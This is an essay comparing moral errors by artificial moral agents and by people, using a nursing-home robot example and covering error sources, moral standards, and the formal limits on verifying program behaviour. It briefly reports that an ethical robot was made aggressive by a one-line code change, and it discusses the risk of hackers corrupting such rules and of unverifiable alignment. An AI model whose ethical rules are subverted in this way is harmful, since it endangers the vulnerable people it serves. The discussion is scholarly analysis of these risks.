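# Moral error in artificial moral agents and in human beings: sources, limits and comparison

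## What counts as a moral error in a person or a machine

A moral error is an act, or a failure to act, that is wrong by some moral standard. People commit moral errors for reasons such as poor teaching or a bad temper. Robots and computer programs now also make choices with moral weight in cars, hospitals and care homes. Their errors have other causes, such as faulty code, missing facts and cameras that fail in the dark. Machine ethics, whose philosophical groundwork dates from a 2005 symposium, studies how such machines could themselves behave ethically, rather than how people ought to build and use them. Some philosophers in the field argue that no moral agent, human or artificial, could be free of error. Whether they are right, and which kind of agent errs more often, depends in part on what counts as an error.

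Suppose a care robot patrols a nursing home at night, with instructions to leave sleeping residents alone and to call a nurse for anyone who has fallen. At two in the morning it comes to a woman lying still on the carpet beside her bed. Its software classifies her as asleep, and the robot moves on. She has a broken hip and lies there until breakfast.

The software missed the fall, but the robot's instructions were decent, and it followed them. A night nurse who glanced in from the door and made the same mistake would also have walked on, and most people would call her careless, not cruel. If the software had correctly registered the fall, but the manufacturer had ranked "finish the round on time" above "call a nurse", the robot would still have rolled on and the woman would have suffered the same harm. A better camera might prevent the first error, but correcting the second would require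 changing the ranking.

### Which machines the comparison covers

An artificial moral agent here means a robot or program that takes morally relevant features of a situation into account and acts on them without a person deciding each case. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, require such an agent to take in information from its surroundings (interactivity), make ethical judgments on its own (autonomy) and cope with complex and new situations (adaptability). Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, falls outside the definition because a human operator makes the final decision.

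The usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His lowest level, the *ethical impact agent*, is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a kettle that can burn a hand. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built good behaviour into it without giving it any representation of ethical principles. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum, but nothing in its program represents honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* represents such principles and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program uses a model of the board to calculate a move. Formosa and Ryan's example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because its program aims at the greatest total happiness. They think engineers could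 probably build a crude version today, and treat whether anyone should as a separate question. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), writes that the only known examples are "adult humans of sound mind".

The comparison is therefore between full ethical agents, all of them human so far, and machines that are implicit or explicit ethical agents. Kettles are excluded because they do not act. Formosa and Ryan would reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full agents, whereas *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) also applies it to implicit agents. The wider usage is more practical here because there were very few explicit agents to study for most of the field's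 history. Winfield, one of Poulsen's co-authors, wrote in 2019 that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. That count may be out of date. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data could qualify if it adjusts to new situations, and some language models now in wide use might meet that test.

The border between the two levels is not sharp, either. Winfield's robot simulates the results of each action open to it, then picks one using harm-minimising rules that his team wrote into the code. He counts it as explicit because it evaluates consequences, but in the same article he calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has no choice about its rules and cannot justify what it does. The night robot in the nursing home looks like a clearer case of an implicit agent. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues,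 describes healthcare robots as implicit agents. On his account, the machine establishes a patient's needs as facts and applies rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", while only the programmers use the ethical principles behind those rules.

We can ask whether the robot should have called a nurse without asking whether it deserves blame. We can therefore accept the objection that none of these machines can commit a moral error, if the objection is about responsibility. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* defends a view of that kind, on which a moral machine would have to be a full moral agent and not merely something that models moral behaviour. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, agree that their systems cannot bear moral responsibility, and want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen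 and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, similarly think the pressing question is what kind of ethical decision-making machines can engage in, rather than whether a machine can be a moral agent or a legal person.

### Bad luck, disagreement and breakdown

As a working definition, a moral error is an act or omission that is wrong by a stated moral standard, whatever caused it. The definition therefore does not depend on blame, but it is also rather broad and needs some limits.

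Bad luck is the hardest thing to separate from moral error. Suppose the robot finds another resident in bed at two o'clock, breathing evenly, and leaves her alone, and ten minutes later she has a stroke. There was nothing to find when the robot checked. Roughly, a bad result is bad luck when an agent in the same position, with sound aims and after every check that one could reasonably ask for, would have done the same thing. The woman on the carpet does not fit that description, because a closer look would have shown where she was lying. The test depends heavily on which checks count as reasonable. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, would reject the distinction and say that leaving the second woman was also wrong, though the robot was not to blame. There seems to be no neutral standard, so anyone who states one has to say whether it judges results or decisions.

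Moral disagreement is easier to distinguish from moral error. Rosas points out that people use "unethical" in two different senses. Sometimes they mean that an agent violated someone's rights out of self-interest, and sometimes only that it faced a dilemma, such as a car having to hit one group or another, and made a choice some of them dislike. In a real dilemma, any decision will look unethical to somebody, so a complaint alone does not establish an error.

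A malfunction is a failure of the machinery, while a moral error is a fault in conduct, and either can occur without the other. If a wheel jams while the robot is carrying towels, the malfunction has no moral significance. If the robot follows a badly ordered list of priorities exactly, it acts wrongly even though every part is working. If it rightly starts a call to the nurse and its transmitter burns out, the breakdown is harmful, but the robot made no wrong choice. A malfunction can also cause a moral error, as when a fault in the program leads the robot to choose wrongly, and the definition includes such cases.

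### Value errors and factual errors

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) generalise the difference between the two versions of the nursing-home story. They argue that an artificial moral agent's reasoning needs one component for what the agent ought to do and another for what it takes to be true, and that either can be defective. A *mistake of intention* concerns the agent's goals or the limits on how it may pursue them. Their examples include a machine that steals paperclips because its only goal is to have as many as possible, and one that respects a limit on how much material it uses but takes the wrong material, such as the family cat to make dinner. An *instrumental mistake* concerns facts, and can be a false belief, a gap in common-sense knowledge, or a wrong prediction of an act's effects.

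"Intention" suggests that somebody meant to do harm, which is misleading for machines and often for people, so this section uses plainer names. A *value error* is a moral error that comes from wrong aims, priorities or limits on action. A *factual error* is a moral error that comes from false or missing beliefs about the situation or about what an act will cause. "Belief" in a machine need not imply an inner life. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, uses the word for an information structure that plays the role in an artificial system that beliefs play in a human one. He models the practical reasoning of people and machines in the same way, provided that the machine reasons more or less as people do. He also borrows the philosopher John Searle's contrast between beliefs, which succeed when they match the world, and desires, which succeed when the world comes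 to match them. An agent can fail in either way, which is why the division between factual and value errors is a natural one.

Badea and Artus also suggest a way of telling the two apart. Designers could write the facts into the agent and then watch for the mistakes that remain. For a single incident, the test is whether the robot would have called a nurse if it had known that the woman had fallen. If so, the error was factual. If it would still have rolled on, better information would not have prevented the error.

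The test gives less clear answers when probabilities are involved. Recognition software typically produces a likelihood rather than a definite statement that someone is asleep, so a designer must decide how likely a fall has to be before the robot goes to check. Let *p* be the probability of a fall, *M* the harm of missing one and *W* the harm of waking a sleeper needlessly. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the designer treats a missed fall as a hundred times worse than a needless waking, the robot should check whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the designer treats the two as equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose the camera works and the software gives a fair estimate of 10 per cent for *p*. A robot that weights the two harms equally does not check. Whoever writes the incident report will probably write "failed to recognise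 a fall", but the robot made a value error, since its estimate was fair and the equal weights kept it from checking.

An agent can also know the facts and the rule and still break the rule. Podschwadek argues that a fully autonomous machine might do so on reflection, after noticing that its moral rules are incomplete or incoherent and ceasing to treat them as binding. He distinguishes this from failing to identify the right act. Here it counts as a value error, since the rules no longer limit what the agent does, though its beliefs about the world may all be true. Weakness of will is harder to classify. A nurse who knows that the woman has fallen, sincerely believes that she ought to help and stays in her chair has no false beliefs, and nothing is wrong with the values she professes. Her case is a value error only if "priorities" means the priorities that govern what she does rather than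 those she professes, and the term has to be read that way if it is to apply to people at all.

### Five sources of error

Neither label refers to a cause. Five causes recur in the comparison between machines and people. For machines, they are coding mistakes, omitted knowledge and sensor failures; for people, they are education and temperament. Most of these causes can lead to either kind of error, as some invented cases set in the same nursing home show.

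| Source | A value error it could cause | A factual error it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | A reversed comparison in the program ranks routine calls above falls | A fault in handling dates makes this year's allergy record look older than one from 1998 |
| Omitted knowledge | Nobody wrote an exception for emergencies into the rule against entering bedrooms at night | The pictures that trained the software include nobody lying on a carpet |
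| Sensor failure | None directly | A smeared lens blurs the floor into the mattress |
| Education | A trainer teaches that residents who ring often can wait | A trainer never mentions that a person may be unable to call out after a stroke |
| Temperament | A quick-tempered nurse ignores a rude resident's bell | An impatient nurse looks in from the door and sees only a shape |

The fault with dates has a real precedent. Moor described what he called a Goodman agent, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and the encyclopaedia entry *Machine ethics* retells the example. Programmers stored years by their last two digits, so after 2000 the program treated new dates as earlier than dates from the late twentieth century. The program had been harmless in 1999, and its code had not changed, but it now worked from false information.

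In Badea and Artus's account, too, missing knowledge can cause both instrumental mistakes and mistakes of intention. They list a lack of common sense among the causes of instrumental mistakes, and they trace mistakes of intention to circumstances that a rule's makers failed to foresee. A faulty sensor causes only instrumental mistakes, because sensors supply information about the world and don't rank what matters. The one exception would be a machine that keeps learning its priorities from what it senses, since a faulty sensor could eventually distort those priorities too. Badea and Artus suggest improving effectors (the parts a machine acts with) as well as sensors to reduce instrumental mistakes. Counting an effector failure as an instrumental mistake seems right if the machine had false information about what its arm could lift, but wrong if the arm simply broke.

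A person's temperament can presumably affect what she notices as well as what she cares about, so it may cause factual errors as well as value errors. The Andersons say that people are prone to getting carried away by their feelings to the point of behaving unethically, and conclude that ethical robots should recognise emotions in others but have none themselves. Podschwadek's list of what interferes with human morality includes cognitive biases and bad information processing as well as weakness of will. The split between human and machine sources of error is loose, because a nurse can have poor eyesight and a machine's training data does for it some of what schooling does for a child.

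### Choosing a standard

All of this depends on "a stated moral standard", and people do not agree on one. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins oppose building artificial moral agents partly because they think universal agreement on an ethical theory is impossible. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, treats the difficulty of teaching a machine correct ethics as one of the two most frequent arguments against such agents. According to Reiter and colleagues, Formosa and Ryan reply that human decisions provoke the same disagreements. This reply is stronger for counting errors than for building machines, because a builder needs an answer for every situation the machine will meet, whereas someone counting errors can leave out the disputed cases.

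A standard of moral error based only on consequences would ignore promises and rights unless they affected the results. Applying one theory throughout would still be the simplest approach, and Winfield's robot suits it because the robot considers only consequences. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told Winfield he could therefore claim that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, but not that it chooses the right action all things considered.

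A safer course is to count only the cases on which the serious theories agree. Formosa and Ryan give the example of killing people purely for fun, which they say is wrong on every plausible view. Leaving an injured woman on the floor to save time is surely another such case. But these cases are easy, so an agent could do well by this measure and still judge subtle cases very badly.

Laws and professional codes cover more of daily work, and they are written before an incident occurs. Formosa and Ryan point to the rules of war and the principles of bioethics as areas of broad, though not universal, consensus, and Rosas would have the law decide what a car does in a dilemma. But a lawful act can still be wrong, and the law itself can be unjust. People can also follow the letter of a code while defeating its purpose. Badea and Artus give the example of taxpayers whose lawyers keep finding legal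 ways to avoid paying what they owe. Judged by the tax code alone, these taxpayers make no error until somebody amends it.

Expert consensus can handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw, and the Andersons use it to build systems that learn from experts' judgments. But it depends heavily on who counts as an expert, any prejudice the experts share would be taken as true, and it gives no answer where they disagree. The Andersons themselves would keep a human in the loop when there is no agreement about the ethics. Podschwadek prefers the everyday morality by which ordinary people hold one another to account, which mixes rules with concern for consequences and follows no single theory. It has the advantage that people already judge each other by it, but it includes whatever a society currently gets wrong.

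The fallen woman is an easy case because she is the victim of an error by any of these standards. Suppose instead that she is unhurt and asks the robot not to tell her daughter about the fall. Respect for her wishes then conflicts with concern for her safety. The home's code may well require a report, and a panel of nurses might disagree about what to do. If the standard is the code, and the code requires a report, a robot or a nurse who keeps her secret has made a moral error. If the standard is agreement among moral theories, neither case is counted as an error.

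## The argument that every moral agent can go wrong

Whichever standard a nursing home adopts, the night robot and the night nurse can both fall short of it. The argument that the same is true of every moral agent, and that this matters for how we judge machines, goes roughly like this:

1. What an agent does depends on its values (its aims, priorities and limits) and on its information about the situation.
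2. An agent first gets its values through a process that it did not control.
3. Every process of that kind can go wrong, and so can every source of information.
4. No test that anyone runs beforehand finds every failure.
5. So every moral agent carries some risk of moral error.
6. People carry this risk, and we still count them as fit to make moral decisions.
7. So the bare possibility of error cannot disqualify machines.

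The first five steps lead to a claim about all moral agents. In the last two, that claim becomes an objection to rejecting machines simply because they can err.

A machine gets its values from programming or training, while a person gets hers from upbringing and schooling, which work on a temperament she did not choose. The nursing-home cases have already shown how these processes and an agent's sources of information can fail.

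Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, gives a reason to accept the step about testing, which may look the most doubtful because engineers often find faults by testing. Every test takes place under particular conditions, and good behaviour under those conditions may not carry over to others, whether the agent is a machine or a person. He compares this with raising children, who may learn to satisfy their parents and teachers and then behave quite differently once they leave for college. When a machine learns, its programmers also cannot be sure exactly what it has learned. Even a formal proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification was right.

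To say that every moral agent is at risk of error means that nobody can be certain in advance that a given agent will never make one. Some lucky nurse may still get through a whole career without a moral error, and so might some robot. The risk can also be very small. If two independent checks each miss one fall in a hundred, both will miss the same fall only once in ten thousand. More checks never bring the figure to zero, and real checks are rarely independent (two cameras both fail when the corridor lights go out). Small risks also add up. A robot that makes fifty checks a night, with one chance in 100,000 of a moral error each time, has about a 17 per cent chance of making at least one in a year.

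Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to Poulsen and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion. She expects that artificial moral agents, like humans, will sometimes make mistakes or not know what to do. She says we trust other people, though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent, because of what they do most of the time, and she suspects we should aim for the same with machines. Anyone who demands perfection from a machine will probably never trust one. Neely does not derive the claim that machines will err. We know from experience that people do wrong, but nobody has built these machines yet, so the claim about them needs support, which the argument above provides.

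### What does not follow

The argument shows only that every moral agent's risk of error is above zero. It does not show that people and machines carry equal risks, or that every machine is acceptable. It applies equally to the most careful nurse in the country and to a robot that tosses a coin at each bedroom door to decide whether to look inside. A care home could still reasonably reject the robot because it errs too often, or reject another machine because its errors, though rare, do terrible harm.

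Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, come close to the issue of error when they discuss machines too complex for anyone to predict, although their case does not rest on the mere possibility of error. They ask why society should treat such machines differently from people, who are unpredictable too. Part of their answer is that society does restrict people in serious matters such as killing, by imprisoning offenders. They add that most of us assume a random person will not intentionally harm us. For machines, they would rather limit the setting, as with AlphaGo, whose designers cannot foresee its moves but which can only play the board game Go.

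Neely calls this a double standard. Society locks up people who have broken its rules and leaves the rest alone, so she sees no reason to assume that a random machine would mean us harm. Her reply works against anyone who presumes bad intentions, but less well against someone who merely lacks evidence. Most adults have met thousands of strangers and come to little harm, and they can guess at a stranger's mind from their own. Nobody has such experience with a new model of robot, so it seems reasonable to ask for more testing of the robot than of a stranger on a bus. It is also odd that the whole exchange is about intentional harm, since the nurse who took the fallen woman for a sleeper intended none.

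### Programming and upbringing

The argument relies on a comparison between programming and upbringing, which Neely makes explicitly. She says that when we trust people, we are partly trusting their parents and their upbringing. To decide whether to trust an advanced machine, we would look at who made it and why, what they programmed it to do, and how far it can learn or alter its own code. Rosas recommends guiding a machine's moral learning as we guide our children's.

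Aristotle's account of moral education gives the likeness some support. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, and that bad practice makes bad builders. A machine that learns from thousands of corrected examples fits this description better than one that follows rules written by a programmer. But Aristotle requires more than good habits of a virtuous person, who must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. The night robot presumably does none of this, yet it could still call a nurse every time it should.

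He also thought that people are partly responsible for their characters. Someone who becomes careless through years of careless acts could have acted otherwise at the start, just as a man who cannot call back a stone he has thrown could have chosen not to throw it. If so, a nurse of fifty has had more control over the process that gave her her values than a child of five has. One answer is that she judged each choice by values she already had, and that the earliest of these came from other people. That answer seems right, if limited, and it is why the argument is only about how an agent *first* gets its values.

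A bigger difference is how easily each process can go wrong. Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues that he and Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. A teacher could not change a nurse that much with a single word. A child who hears one bad lesson usually hears from other teachers too, and she can ask why, or refuse. However, developers can fix a robot overnight by releasing a new version, and nobody can repair a bad upbringing that quickly. The likeness between the two processes shows that both can fail, but not how often they do.

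Temperament resembles a machine's design in that the agent had no say in it. In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Thomas Nagel used the term *constitutive luck* for luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. He noted that people condemn one another for being cold or envious, even though such feelings are largely outside their control. However, a designer chose the night robot's threshold for checking on a resident, and we can ask her for her reasons, whereas nobody chose the nurse's short temper. The resemblance is closer for a machine that learns, since its makers may not know what tendencies it has picked up. Whether somebody chose the trait matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't affect whether the agent might err, because a bad threshold leaves the woman on the floor either way.

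### Why machines might err less

Several writers have argued that machines could make fewer moral errors than people do. The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes furthest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote him as writing that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral", and he argues that we should leave the planet to machines, which would be imperfect but a vast improvement on us. The Andersons, in Poulsen and colleagues, largely agree with his view of humans but reject his proposal that machines replace them. They say that evolution has led people to favour themselves and their own group, which often produces unethical behaviour, and that designers can build machines without this bias. They hope that people would then improve by taking such machines as role models.

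Rosas argues that natural selection gave people both a selfish drive and the psychological mechanisms that make cooperation possible, so they are both selfish and moral. When they do wrong, they usually know the rules but are tempted to put themselves, their relatives or their group first. Designers could hard-wire impartiality into a machine and leave out the egocentric bias. The result would be what Kant called a "holy will", which follows the moral law without a struggle. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a related case for military robots. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he would program them with the laws of war, and they would not rape or pillage, though how much of an improvement this would be depends on how human soldiers behave.

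These points concern value errors that come from temperament, and they have some force there. A robot with no desire for loot will not loot. But a perfectly impartial robot soldier can still mistake a shepherd for a sniper. A machine with no interests of its own can also serve other people's interests. If a carmaker had its cars favour their buyers, the cars would be partial without feeling any temptation. The Andersons' approach offers some protection, because it is based on how we would want machines to treat us. They liken this to John Rawls's thought experiment of choosing principles of justice without knowing what position in society one will occupy.

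Formosa and Ryan argue from speed instead of character. Suppose a driver must either swerve into a tree, which will kill her, or carry on and kill a child. She will act on instinct because she has no time to think. A self-driving car might have time to weigh the moral considerations, and they hold that it is morally better to do so before a life-and-death decision. So the car could act better than the driver. Presumably, though, its designers settled most of the question months earlier. That may be an advantage, but a car that weighs the considerations perfectly will still choose badly if it has mistaken the child for an object, such as a cardboard box.

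In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield says that testing one of his own robots on a balanced dilemma taught him that robots do not resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. He calls the belief that they do a fallacy. His robots were simple prototypes, so his conclusion does not settle the question for later systems.

### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan thinks that removing some human faults may magnify others. He sorts the possible designs for machines with general intelligence into three kinds. *Inhuman* agents follow moral rules without understanding them as people do. *Better-Human* agents reason somewhat like people, but their designers have tried to remove sources of error such as selfishness and weakness of will. *Human-Like* agents have a moral psychology like ours, faults included.

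Rosas's holy will is one of the Better-Human designs, which Arvan worries could lead to zealotry. Arvan's example is Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably. Thanos is neither selfish nor especially unpredictable. He dismisses objections to his plan as mere partiality, people's concern for themselves and for others now alive, and a machine without partiality might agree with him. Many philosophers think that morality requires impartiality, but many people, including philosophers, also believe that there can be too much of it. Nobody has established how much is right, so a designer who removes favouritism has no agreed point at which to stop.

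The other designs also have problems. Arvan imagines an Inhuman agent that serves human preferences except those for making others suffer, with "suffering" defined as visible signs of severe distress such as screaming and weeping. It would plausibly stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to his room, and it would have tried to stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis. A Human-Like agent could understand that such cases are exceptions, but it would feel the same temptations we do and perhaps have far greater abilities. It would also plausibly be a person with rights, in which case we could not control it as we liked.

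Arvan's cases come largely from films and the history of dictatorships, so they show what could happen but give little idea of how likely it is. They also depend heavily on how broad the agent's task is. A night robot that pays equal attention to popular and unpopular residents corrects a human fault, and it is hard to see how this would lead it to sacrifice half of them. Arvan himself says that the control problems for self-driving cars are far from solved but increasingly well understood. The trilemma is therefore a serious difficulty for Rosas, who has in mind machines that can reason about any subject, but a much smaller one for a machine with a single job.

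### Faults that come from people

One might doubt that machines make errors of their own, since people write the faulty code, leave out the missing fact and buy the cheap sensor. On this view, comparing machines with people is just comparing people with people, and no machine can be better than its makers. Rosas accepts part of this, since he holds the designer responsible when a machine behaves badly because it reasoned wrongly about the facts.

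Most machine errors probably trace back to a human error, but machines need not err as often as their makers. People who make mistakes in arithmetic built cash machines that are, as Rosas says, completely reliable at sums. Engineers can work slowly, check one another and correct a fault once they find it, whereas a nurse on a night shift may have to decide quickly. Pupils also pick up their teachers' failings, and some still turn out better than their teachers. Inherited faults are worse in machines in one way, because a single slip can reach every copy. When a program learns a bad habit that nobody intended or could have foreseen, it seems strained to call the habit its maker's error. The maker's errors also have to be counted separately from the machine's, since a robot may act wrongly many times because of one programming error.

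A machine can also go wrong because someone other than its maker interferes with it. A small change was enough to make Winfield's robot aggressive because its ethical rules took up only a few lines of code, which became a single point of weakness. Winfield says in Poulsen and colleagues that hackers can attack any robot, but he considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because corrupting their rules is so dangerous. If he is right, trying to make machines ethical creates a new risk. Poulsen answers that misuse in general is not a good reason to stop research. That is fair for laboratory research, but less reassuring for a robot already working among frail people. An attack could affect many robots at once, whereas a criminal can usually bribe or deceive only one nurse at a time.

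### Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections

A lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, and a lawnmower has a guard over its blades, but neither has moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that safe design is enough for robots too, and that the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with something else of value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. Fabio Fossa, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating, and a robot that goes on feeding her. Many people would say that the robot is acting wrongly, even though it is perfectly safe and never injures her.

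Robbins later proposed that engineers "envelop" such machines, as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes in a box. For self-driving cars, the box would be special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that everyone outside the zones would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that even inside them one car can break down in front of another. So the zones would reduce the occasions for error without removing the risk. But people first decide whether to use a machine where hard choices arise, and Formosa and Ryan's cases become reasons to give a machine moral reasoning only after someone has decided to automate the job.

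Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also question what "better" could mean. They argue that calling machines morally better than people assumes that there are moral truths and that we can know them. If a machine discovered a truth that had escaped everyone else, we would have to take its superiority on faith. Its consistency, too, would be a benefit only if its answers were right. Formosa and Ryan say that their own argument needs no such assumption, since they claim only that considering the moral issues before a life-and-death choice is better than not considering them. Rosas rejects the objection more bluntly, saying that few of us would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction, so we already have a moral minimum that machines should share. Neely points out that people act without waiting for philosophers to settle on the correct principles.

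These replies seem sufficient for clear cases. If there were no standard, it would be just as meaningless to say that people are better than machines. The objection is stronger for new and disputed cases. It is also right about consistency, since a consistent machine that gets one case wrong will get every similar case wrong.

Some philosophers hold that moral judgment requires moral emotions. If they are right, artificial moral agents would need emotions, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought in 2018 were "not even on the horizon". Formosa and Ryan doubt that what is essential for people is essential for every agent. Emotions mislead people as well as guide them, and a machine might manage with a substitute that involves no feeling, such as the coded counterpart of guilt that Arkin and his colleagues have explored. Suppose a night nurse glances into a room, sees a shape and walks on,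 but then feels uneasy and goes back. A robot could do the same by following a rule to look again whenever its estimate is uncertain. It is an open question whether such rules would cover situations that nobody thought of, which are the ones where unease is most useful.

Their remaining objection is that we may have reason not to use machines even if they might reason better than we do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that Aristotle thought gaining moral understanding through practice was necessary to a good life, and people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill. In Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which he says has never been shown to be true, but a doubtful prediction about writing is little evidence about nursing. Neely remarks, more usefully, that she does not give all her arithmetic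 to a calculator. Formosa and Ryan think it would be perverse to refuse better decision-makers just so that we can go on making worse decisions ourselves, and they expect people to keep practising moral judgement through their relationships, elections and novels.

They do advise caution in care work, because that work exercises important moral skills, and this is surely right. If the robot takes over the night rounds, the nurses it calls will have had less practice than their predecessors at judging what to do. A home that compared error rates a few years later might find that the nurses' rate had risen partly because of the robot.

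### Blame and repentance

When the nurse learns that she walked past a woman with a broken hip, she can feel remorse, apologise and resolve to look properly next time. Her employer can discipline her. None of this makes sense for the robot yet. This difference matters for the step from people's fallibility to machines', which assumes that people are fit to make moral decisions because their risk of error is tolerable. They may instead be fit because they can answer for their errors.

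Formosa and Ryan find several worries under this heading. People may blame a robot when they should blame its maker, nobody may be fully responsible, and it is unclear what it would mean to punish a robot. Their practical answer is that the law can make manufacturers or owners responsible for what a self-driving car does, or require users to pay a tax or buy insurance against the risks they impose on others. They compare this to owning a dog, since an owner can be responsible for what the dog does without having full control over it. They also acknowledge that compulsory insurance will not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

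Repentance is harder to replace. It makes a repeat of the wrong less likely, and it acknowledges the wrong to the person who suffered it. A software update can prevent repeats, perhaps more reliably than remorse, but it cannot acknowledge the wrong, although the manufacturer can apologise. How much this matters depends on what responsibility is. Arvan describes a forward-looking view on which people can be responsible because praise and blame encourage them to choose well. If responsibility requires nothing more, correcting a machine is not so different from blaming a person. On a Kantian view, responsibility also requires the ability to bind oneself freely to the moral law, so the two have almost nothing in common. Sceptics about free will hold that determinism or luck deprives everyone of the control that responsibility requires, in which case neither the nurse nor the robot is responsible.

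If people qualify because they can answer for what they do, the conclusion about machines still holds but helps the machines' defenders less. The possibility of error would not disqualify the robot, but its inability to answer for an error might, unless someone else answered for it. In the nursing home, a manager would presumably have to go to the injured woman and take responsibility for what the robot did.

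## Why no code, training set or sensor can rule out error

The case that every moral agent can err has so far relied mostly on examples, but parts of it can be more exact for machines. It involves three limits, all of which are easy to overstate. Two are mathematical limits, on what anyone can prove about programs in general and on how well anyone can interpret an ambiguous picture. The third, missing knowledge, rests on philosophical argument, which is weaker support than a theorem.

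### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, while others run for ever because they repeat a step whose end condition never comes true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write a checker that reads any program and its input and always correctly determines whether the program will stop. Running the program and waiting does not settle the question, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day.

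The proof is by contradiction. If such a checker existed, an engineer could put it inside a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes a program as input and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the answer is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When the engineer gives Contrary its own code, the checker has to predict what Contrary itself will do, and Contrary then does the opposite. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so no checker can always be right.

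Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial property of program behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. "Never leaves a fallen resident on the floor" is such a property, provided someone can define it precisely. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a version of Turing's trick, in which a program runs the safety checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The theorem covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that a program can still decide questions about another program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

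*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a moral choice subject to this limit. A villainous engineer who claims to have reformed delivers software to control a railway junction, with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train towards people working on the track, and must detain her if it can. The code determines which answer is right. Yet whatever program controls the robot, there is some software for which it will either answer wrongly or never answer. If it never answers, it may detain an innocent woman indefinitely. Englert and colleagues prove that this remains true even if her software always finishes quickly.

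They admit that the situation is artificial and leave open whether such cases are rare. The situation also depends on an unusual task, since the night robot in the nursing home does not need to analyse anybody's software before it calls a nurse. The theorem matters more to the people who have to approve the robot, because no general method can correctly certify or reject every program a manufacturer might submit.

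In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws the much stronger conclusion that machines which infer their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents, because the halting problem means that nobody can guarantee they will always reach a decision. This requirement seems too demanding. A programmer can guarantee a decision by setting a time limit, so that the robot calls a nurse if it has no answer within two seconds. The call may be unnecessary, but it is still a decision. People also sometimes freeze in an emergency, and we usually still regard them as moral agents.

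### What verification can prove

The theorems are about all programs at once, and many particular programs are easy to check. Melo and colleagues stress that the limit applies to *arbitrary* systems. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Its possible inputs are finite, so in principle someone could test them all. But a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, which is too many to test in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking such networks over all their inputs is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case. It adds that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

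Melo and colleagues would therefore build systems from parts with proven properties, or add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. The filter works only if someone can define "unacceptable" correctly.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, give an example of a proof about a particular program. They rewrote the part of Winfield's robot that predicts the results of each available action and keeps the least harmful actions. In their scenario, two people are walking towards a hole and the robot can head them off. They used *model checking*, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system.

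They first placed the robot and the two people on a simulated grid of five squares by five, with the hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but they could not prove that nobody fell in, because someone sometimes did. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help. One of the two people never fell, while the other fell with a probability of about 72 per cent. The grid was very crude, so these figures are weak evidence about physical robots.

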